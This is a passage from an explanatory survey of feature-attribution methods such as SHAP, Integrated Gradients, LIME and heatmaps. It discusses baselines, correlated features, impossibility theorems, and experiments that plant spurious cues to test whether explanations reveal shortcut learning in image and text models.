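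The bicycle model shows that this method can disagree with SHAP. On the line from an empty workshop to one frame and three pairs of wheels, frames are always scarcer, so they get a score of 1 and the wheels get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and say that choosing between the two results is somewhat subjective. This method's result is more useful to someone who wants to know what is limiting production, while SHAP's is more useful to someone who wants to know which parts a bicycle needs.

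The baseline can also hide a fault. If a feature's value equals the baseline's, the first factor in the formula is zero, and so is the score. A black marker on an X-ray would score zero against a black baseline even if the model's diagnosis depended on it. So would a blood-oxygen level of 0 that stands for a missing measurement, if the baseline sets every feature to 0. An auditor who suspects such a cue should use a baseline with different values for those features.

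### From single predictions to a global ranking

To rank features globally, people usually average the absolute values of their scores over many examples, because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel. In the hospital data, the six patients' illness scores are −3, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 3, which average to zero. Their average absolute value is 1.67, compared with 0.5 for the emergency column. Like the SHAP scores in the noise simulation, these averages show which features the model uses, whether or not those features improve its accuracy.

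An average can still hide a rare fault. Suppose the hospital model also adds five days for a transfer code that one patient in 100 has. The code scores 4.95 for those patients and −0.05 for everyone else, so its average size is only about 0.1. It would rank well below the emergency column, although it has the largest single score of any feature. Sorting the features by their largest scores as well helps to find such faults.

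Auditors can use the global ranking to choose which features to question, and the local scores to see which predictions depend on them. Local scores also help auditors examine the model's worst errors and predictions that seem too confident. Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME for people who only have time to read a few explanations. It picks a small set of representative examples that don't repeat one another.

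Data preparation can affect how SHAP ranks features. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk in a large British health database, ranked 38 features by SHAP for two models. The first used random draws in place of missing values, which hides any information in whether a measurement exists. The second was retrained to handle missing values itself. The same six features, including age and a genetic risk score, came top both times, but length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th. The researchers based their interpretation mainly on features that ranked high in both lists. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that even grouping ages into bands can change how important age appears in a person's SHAP scores.

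### Two ways to treat an absent feature

The two versions of SHAP from the first section differ in how they fill in absent features to compute v(S). The marginal version chooses values without regard to the features it keeps, while the conditional version uses only values that fit them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. Kernel SHAP still uses the marginal version by default, as *RelShap* (2026) notes.

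The choice between the conditional and marginal versions matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We want to explain the prediction for an example where both equal 1. If we know only that x2 = 1, the expected value of x1 is 0.9 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal version.

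| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction, no features known | 0 | 0 |
| Only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x2 known | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 |
| Score of x2 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 |

Each score is the average of the feature's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second. For example, in the conditional version, x1 adds only 0.1 if x2 has already raised the expected prediction to 0.9.

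An auditor who read the conditional scores as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it uses x2 almost as much as x1. If x2 were a suspicious column, such as a scanner number, the auditor might report a shortcut that doesn't exist. A model that outputs x2 instead would get nearly the same scores, 0.45 for x1 and 0.55 for x2. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 0.5 for either model, and the auditor can no longer tell from them which feature the model uses.

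The marginal scores describe the formula correctly, but they can mislead in a different way. Examples with x2 = 1 get an average prediction of 0.9, compared with 0 overall, but an auditor who sees that x2 has a score of 0 might conclude that the predictions have nothing to do with it. If x2 were a protected attribute, x1 would be acting as a proxy for it, and the marginal scores would not reveal this.

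*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same model with two identical yes-or-no features to argue for the marginal version. The paper argues that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features affect one another in the outside world, so one should measure an input's influence by setting it to a value and leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for the conditional version, argues against the marginal version because it extrapolates, like ordinary shuffling, and the model's output for implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance.

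The experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrate what each version is good for. One used a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not among the model's features, but the conditional version gave it credit because it correlates with them. In another, the researchers took a model of loan defaults and replaced each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that such a replacement makes. The conditional version did better when the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Its ranking found more of the 40.

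For an audit of a fixed model, the marginal version is the better default, for the same reason that ordinary shuffling is. The proof that Shapley's rule is unique doesn't determine how to define v, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that several "Shapley values" exist for the same model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on the same models and found that none was best on every measure. Those that concentrated the credit on a few features were also more sensitive to small changes in the input.

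### Why a score of zero can mislead

Even when a model has only one feature, so that correlation can't be a problem, a zero score doesn't show that the prediction is insensitive to it. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and we want to explain the prediction at x = 1. Three models give the following results:

| Model | Prediction at x = 1 | If x rises slightly | Average prediction | SHAP score |
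|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | no change | 1 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 until x = 2, then falls back to 0 | 1 | rises | 1 | 0 |
| Falls from 2 to 0 until x = 2, then rises back to 2 | 1 | falls | 1 | 0 |

With a single feature, the score is the prediction minus the average prediction. This difference is zero for all three models. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of x = 3 would also give each model a score of zero, since each predicts 1 there.

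Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen at any example and with any number of features. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. The baseline may be a set of examples, as in SHAP, or a single one, as in Integrated Gradients.
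- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the example's value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, whatever the model does in that neighbourhood, the class includes versions that continue with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which are themselves made of straight-line pieces, meet this condition.

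The proof generalises the three curves. It starts with any behaviour near the example, such as a rise, and builds an additive model around it. The two axioms then fix the feature's score as its effect at the example minus its average effect over the baseline. That average depends partly on the curve far from the example, so choosing the slope there can produce any score without changing the curve nearby. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the example can therefore get identical scores.

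No test based on the scores alone can therefore reliably tell sensitive models from insensitive ones. A test's success rates on the worst-case sensitive model and the worst-case insensitive model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. One can't infer from a zero score that the model ignores the feature, or from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that made the first inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of survival.

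### Experiments, and the alternative of asking the model directly

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often real models mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular data sets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three image data sets. For each data set they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting point, and tested the scores on 20 held-out examples.

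To find out which features a prediction was sensitive to, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how much the output varied. A feature counted as sensitive if the variation exceeded a high threshold, taken from 100 other examples. They then tested whether the size of a feature's score predicted this, and whether the score predicted if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output.

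SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the example, did much better on some of the tables. Every method was close to chance on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. To test whether a prediction is sensitive to a feature, the auditor draws random values near the current one and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and a change of ε somewhere within a distance δ would matter. The probability that n random tries all miss such a change is at most (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has at most a 0.6 probability of missing the change, so five tries catch it at least 92%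 of the time.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, with the same settings, testing ten pixels that might form a watermark takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. For one feature, the approach is hardly more than an ICE curve, which would immediately distinguish the three models in the table.

### How far the theorem reaches

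The theorem does not cover linear models. For these, the marginal SHAP score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so a score of zero means that either the model ignores the feature or the example has the average value. The theorem as stated also excludes tree models, because they predict in steps rather than along slopes. But a tree model could approximate the curves in the table with small steps, so this exclusion gives little protection in practice.

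Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover features with only two values, and many suspected cues are of this kind, such as the presence of a billing code. In an additive model, the marginal SHAP score of a yes-or-no feature is its effect multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If some examples have the code and others don't, the score is zero only when the effect is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but their proof doesn't cover it either.

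The theorem also concerns one example at a time. In the second model in the table, x scores 0 at x = 1, but −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. Its average absolute score over the whole range is 0.5, so x would still show up in a global ranking. An auditor should therefore be most cautious about clearing a feature based on its score for a single prediction.

The experiments have a similar limit because they tested small changes. Replacing one scanner with another or removing a watermark can be a large change, for which a comparison with a distant baseline may work better than a local slope. A method that performs near chance on the local task therefore won't necessarily perform near chance at finding shortcuts. Researchers have tested the ability to find shortcuts more directly by planting known cues in the data.

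In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) help explain when the scores do follow the slopes. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give zero to any feature the model never uses. For a smooth model, the scores from these methods equal the slopes times the distance from the baseline, plus an error. If small changes in the model also cause only small changes in the scores, the error is at most proportional to the model's curvature. The error is therefore small for a nearly straight model, but it can be large if the model bends sharply between the example and the baseline, as in the table.

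Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and so keep only linearity. They build scores from those of very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One natural choice of scores for these boxes gives the partial dependence plot, with all values of the other features weighted equally.

### The case for Shapley values

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to divide the difference between one prediction and the average among the features, not to measure sensitivity to small changes. For some purposes, that division is what people need. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about completeness using a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer who pays 300 euros more than average may want to know how much of that comes from age and how much from the car. A zero for age would mean that age added nothing to the difference, even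 if the premium would change when the customer is a year older. Similarly, when retraining changes which of two correlated features ranks higher, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) attributes the problem to reliance on a single model, not to SHAP.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, agree that current SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers. They blame the way SHAP applies Shapley's rule, not the rule itself, and propose a new definition of the scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples of misleading scores, including one for a model with just two features, and adds that the popular SHAP software worsens the problem because it only approximates the scores.

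*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The most useful items for an auditor are how the method treats absent features and what it compares the input with. Without these two items, an auditor can't tell whether the score of 0.45 in the example with correlated features means that the model uses x2.

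### When removing a feature confuses the model

With images and text, the way a method removes a feature can distort the scores even if the features are uncorrelated. LIME and SHAP often black out part of an image or replace words with a placeholder, and the model may never have seen such inputs in training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classified as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

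Blacking out parts of the scans generally biased predictions towards "healthy". An attribution method could therefore treat an empty corner of a scan as evidence of a tumour, only because covering it lowers the predicted probability of one. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They run it on complete and partly blacked-out inputs, then fit a linear adjustment to its outputs so that the predictions for the blacked-out inputs match those for the complete ones as closely as possible. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so they recommend a separate adjustment for each amount.

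They tested this on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables, and measured the bias by how much the mix of predicted classes shifted when features were missing. The adjustment often reduced the bias more than retraining did. It also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings on the brain scans, where the top-ranked parts of the image better preserved the original prediction on their own. Boosted trees can handle missing values without replacing them, but using this ability made the bias worse on two of the three tabular data sets.

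The adjustment also changes the model being explained, so an auditor learns about the deployed model only if the developers deploy the adjustment too or the auditor confirms the finding on the original model.

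## Whether heatmaps and word scores reveal shortcuts: tests with planted cues

Auditors of image models often plot pixel scores as a heatmap, hoping that a shortcut will show up as a bright patch in the wrong place. Researchers have tested this with planted cues, adding a spurious feature to the training data so that they know what the heatmap should show. The results have been much less encouraging than two well-known earlier cases, which made finding shortcuts this way look easy.

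### The snow and the watermark

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs they had chosen so that the wolves were in snow and the huskies were not. When the model mistook a husky for a wolf, the parts of the image that LIME highlighted were mostly snow.

In the second case, nobody had planted the cue. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which was more common on pictures of horses than of cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the model, dividing its output among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

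Lapuschkin's team developed a method called SpRAy that groups similar heatmaps automatically, so that nobody has to study thousands of them one by one. If a model classifies some images by a watermark in the corner, their heatmaps should form their own cluster. A person could then find the watermark by looking at a few images from each cluster, even without suspecting it in advance.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and very few images that broke the link between the cue and the answer. Most of the methods they tested for repairing a model need labels showing which images contain the cue, and they wanted to get these labels from SpRAy's clusters. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe. The most consistent repair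 method in their comparison doesn't need the labels. It adds images to the training data that have been edited just enough to reverse the model's decision.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and some methods still produced similar heatmaps. A network with random weights has learned nothing from the data, so those heatmaps can't have shown what the original network had learned. Guided backpropagation, one of a family of methods with this weakness, computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, and its heatmaps hardly depend on the network's higher layers.

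### Three cues in X-rays and dog pictures

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation method could alert an engineer to a shortcut she doesn't know about. In their hypothetical example, she receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays, and the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

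To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, the researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

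They then checked that each network had really learned the cue, with a measure they call the spurious score:

1. Take images without the cue that the network does not assign to the cue's class.
2. Add the cue to each image.
3. Compute the share of images that the network now assigns to the cue's class.

If 180 of 200 such images switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Their results therefore concern networks that rely on a cue almost completely, and partial reliance could be harder to detect.

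To judge the heatmaps, they used an index of visual similarity. Two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one. They made three main comparisons:

- Detection: on images with the cue, does the heatmap of a cue-reliant network resemble an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue?
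- False alarm: on the same images, does the heatmap of a clean network resemble that ideal heatmap too?
- Cause for concern: on images without the cue, do the heatmaps of the two networks resemble each other? If they do, the engineer has nothing to notice.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: detection | Tag: false alarm | Tag: cause for concern | Blur: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
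| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network didn't. With the dog pictures, the plain gradient had a detection score of 0.71 and a false-alarm score of 0.76, so the clean network's heatmap looked more like a sign of the shortcut than the heatmap of the network that used it. Guided backpropagation was best at detection and worst for false alarms in nearly every case, as expected, because it mostly traces what is visible in the image.

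The blurred background was much harder to detect than the tag. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps don't reveal a network's reliance on a cue when the image lacks that cue. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, but for the other methods, a score below 0.4 means that the two networks' heatmaps differed quite a lot. To judge whether an engineer should find that suspicious, we would also need to know how much the heatmaps of two clean networks differ.

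They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept in the network's internal activations, then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move towards the concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but did poorly on the blur. It also worked only if the auditor thought to test the right concept. The scores for clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, did not reveal that the network relied on the tag.

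One variant of TCAV generates candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a given prediction. For an image with the tag, the most influential training images tended to have the tag too. Again, someone has to choose an image with the tag and notice what the most influential training images have in common.

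When an auditor already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend drawing heatmaps for the class that the cue predicts, using images that contain the cue. A heatmap for another class or another image may well miss it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that classified dog breeds. Participants saw the model's predictions, in most cases with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

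| Explanation | Not told: clean model | Not told: cue-reliant model | Told: clean model | Told: cue-reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the cue-reliant model. Heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered that model's rating by a point even among participants who had not been warned about the cues. But the resulting rating of 3 is in the middle of the scale, and would be unlikely to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models the same rating.

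### Can a machine read what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used to score heatmaps. They made artificial heatmaps for a simple task with a planted stripe. A heatmap that highlights the stripe perfectly has a detection score of 1, but heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965. The index also doesn't work for TCAV scores or lists of training images, so it can't be used to compare different kinds of explanation.

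Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network relied on the cue, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found nothing in the explanations that reveals the shortcut.

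In theory, the loss of an ideal classifier, measured in bits, equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This divergence is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three cues.

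| Explanation | First collection (dSprites) | Second collection (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Explanations therefore contain information about shortcuts, sometimes a great deal, though much of it is invisible to people. In the second collection, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. An ideal heatmap of such an image would show only the shape, whichever network produced it, and in the artificial example the classifier could only guess for these images. With the real heatmaps, it must have used some other trace that the shortcut left.

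This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The paper's title refers to unknown cues, but each classifier learned from 140 networks already known to rely on a cue or not, and those that did all relied on the same cue the classifier later had to detect. An engineer with one finished model and no suspected cue has no such collection. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

### A watermark that stood out in every heatmap

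The horse case remained evidence that a heatmap can expose a cue nobody had suspected. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that it rests on two observations, that the heatmap highlighted the watermark and that the watermark was more common in one class. They asked whether the heatmap highlighted the watermark because it was more common in that class.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, they put a pale, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, they put it on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They then tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the average AUROC.

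| Training data | Test: confounded | Test: balanced | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the answer, but only to 0.86 when no images had watermarks. The smaller drop makes sense because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the images. Removing every watermark shifts all the predictions towards "cat", but having watermarks on half the images also changes the ranking.

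If heatmaps show what a model has learned, the watermark should be prominent for these networks and much less so for the others. Clark and colleagues measured prominence by dividing the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance. They tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, the older deconvolution method and two variants of LRP, with the same settings as in the horse study.

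The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of confounded or balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar results.

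Heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one in training. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced images and to 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their predictions. If relying on a feature means being affected by it, a heatmap that highlights the watermark is partly right. It is harder to defend the heatmaps for networks trained on confounded and balanced images, which were almost the same even though only the confounded group lost accuracy when the watermark became uninformative.

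Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But the gradient version of SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks.

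The baseline probably explains the result for Integrated Gradients. It is usually zero, and values near it get little credit. A pale watermark has high values under the normal code but values close to zero under the reversed one. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP highlighted the watermark under both codes, which suggests they respond more to edges than to brightness.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures with the same confound but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness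 extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut, which is what an auditor would want.

The study tested only one common type of network for each task, with the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues also did not control how informative the animals themselves were, so they cannot rule out that some heatmaps gave the animal even more importance than the watermark. And they ignored the sign of the scores. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should consistently push predictions towards "dog", while in a balanced network it should push them in no consistent direction. A heatmap with different colours for positive and negative scores might therefore distinguish the two networks.

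All five methods also gave the watermark slightly more importance after confounded training than after balanced training, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. One heatmap can't reveal such a small difference, but comparing several models over many images might.

### Comparing several models over a whole data set

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a comparison of this kind, called OSCAR. It tests whether a model relies on a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex, even if people can't see any sign of the attribute in the image. It works as follows:

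1. Train a baseline model for the same task on data in which the attribute does not predict the answer.
2. Train another model to predict the attribute itself.
3. Make heatmaps of the test images for both of these models and for the audited one.
4. Divide the images into regions, and rank the regions of each heatmap by their average importance.
5. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all images.
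6. Measure how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after removing what each shares with the baseline.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Let r12 be the correlation between the rankings of the audited model and the attribute model, and let r13 and r23 be their correlations with the baseline. The partial correlation is:

(r12 − r13 × r23) / √[(1 − r13²)(1 − r23²)]

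If r12 is 0.6, r13 is 0.8 and r23 is 0.75, the result is 0, because the similarity to the baseline explains all the agreement. If r12 is still 0.6 but r13 is 0.2 and r23 is 0.3, the result is 0.58, which suggests that the audited model uses the same regions as the attribute model for some other reason. All three models receive the same test images, so bright or sharp-edged regions should affect all three rankings. Adjusting for the baseline can therefore remove some of the effect that Clark and colleagues found.

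In one experiment, the researchers trained the audited model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The training data included 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The audited model's partial correlation with the model that predicted gender was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the choice of regions. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for a lung condition and sex in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans.

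The more useful evidence comes from weakening the shortcut by adding blond men and other rare combinations to the training data. As the researchers added more of these examples, accuracy rose for the group where it was lowest, and the partial correlation fell, becoming negative for the photographs and approaching zero for the X-rays. Checking only whether the network's internal activations contained the attribute would have missed the difference. In one type of network, a simple classifier predicted gender from the activations with an AUROC of 0.98 when the model relied on the shortcut and 0.97 when its training data were balanced.

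Achara and colleagues also used the region scores to weaken the shortcut in trained models, by reducing the weight of suspicious regions. In one hair-colour network, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 21% to 75%. Randomly shuffling the weights left it at about 21% on average. The same method helped little with the X-rays, perhaps because signs of the lung condition don't appear in a fixed location.

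OSCAR can't discover a cue that nobody has thought of. The auditor has to name the attribute, have labels for it and collect enough balanced data to train the baseline. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of a face or body.

### Looking for the cue in the training images

A heatmap of a test image can't highlight something that isn't there, even if its absence caused the error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not in the test pictures. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often classified the test sheep as cows.

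For one of these errors, they drew a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights the regions most influential in a network's later layers. It mainly highlighted the sheep, which tells an engineer nothing about the red square. They then looked for the cause in the training data instead:

1. For the test picture and each training picture, compute how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss.
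2. Compare the two lists of slopes. If they point in a similar direction, more training on that training picture would also reduce the error on the test picture.
3. For the most influential training pictures, compute how much each pixel contributes to this similarity, and draw the result as a heatmap.

The most influential pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square. In a further test, as a larger share of the training pictures contained the square, the network relied on it more and the method gave it more importance. This test matters because, given Clark and colleagues' results, a bright red square might stand out in a heatmap even if the network didn't rely on it.

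Bacha and George also checked the pixel scores on a collection of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in an influential picture, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but uncertain at 70%.

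This method comes closer than OSCAR to finding an unsuspected cue, since the auditor can start with just a wrong prediction. But the auditor also needs the training data and the network's weights, which outsiders often lack. The planted square was easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would recognise something as subtle as a blurred background.

### Planted words

Researchers can plant cues in text in much the same way. They might insert a made-up word into every positive film review in the training data, then add the word to negative reviews to check that the model now calls them positive. A good attribution method should give this word the highest score, and its success rate is the share of reviews in which it does. Words are easier to score than pixels because researchers don't have to judge whether two heatmaps look alike.

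Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol of this kind in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the results, how well a method worked depended on the task, the cue and other properties of the data. Success in one test is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another model. An auditor who plans to rely on word scores should first plant a cue in data from the task being audited and check which methods find it.

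A score for each word also can't fully describe some shortcuts. Suppose a review is positive whenever one made-up word comes before another, and negative when the order is reversed. A method could correctly give both words high scores, but the auditor couldn't learn from those scores that the order matters.

Xiaochuang Han and colleagues showed in 2020 that lists of influential training texts can also reveal a language model's reliance on artefacts in its data. But as Adebayo and colleagues point out, Han's team already knew which artefact they were looking for.

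### Hiding a named concept

Models that write text about images need a different approach because they output a sentence rather than a single class. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model relies on a concept by hiding that concept in pictures. The auditor names the concept, such as "smiling", and a separate model that links words to images finds the 50 pictures that match it best. The method then locates and hides the concept in each picture and records the change in the audited model's output. If the model's probability for "male" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the smile is hidden, the score for that picture is 0.3.

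The method ranks concepts over many pictures by dividing each concept's average score by the standard deviation of its scores. This lowers the rank of concepts with noisy measurements, but it can also hide a strong effect that occurs in only some pictures. For example, a concept with an average score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a ratio of 0.75, so it ranks below a concept whose average and standard deviation are both 0.05, which has a ratio of 1.

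Tokas and colleagues compared these rankings with reference rankings, which they made by hiding concepts whose exact locations they knew. For three networks trained on celebrity photographs, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. For more varied scenes, it fell to between 0.26 and 0.34, and TCAV's fell to between 0.03 and 0.12. The comparison favours their method, since both the method and the reference rankings depend on hiding things. The comparison also can't test concepts without a location, such as lighting, and would probably have trouble with a blurred background for the same reason.

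They then tested ten captioning models, including GPT-4o. For each caption, they added up the model's probabilities for words such as "he" and subtracted those for words such as "she". In nine of the ten models, a tie was among the 20 objects, out of 79, that pushed captions most strongly towards male words. A toaster was among them in eight models. A cake was among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards female words in seven models, and a hair dryer in six.

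These results are more credible because they agree with earlier studies that used hand-labelled images. But a patch that hides a tie may also cover part of the collar and shirt. The captioning model may also react to the patch itself, as the brain-scan network did when Sridhar and colleagues blacked out irrelevant areas.

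## Checking for reliance on protected attributes and their proxies

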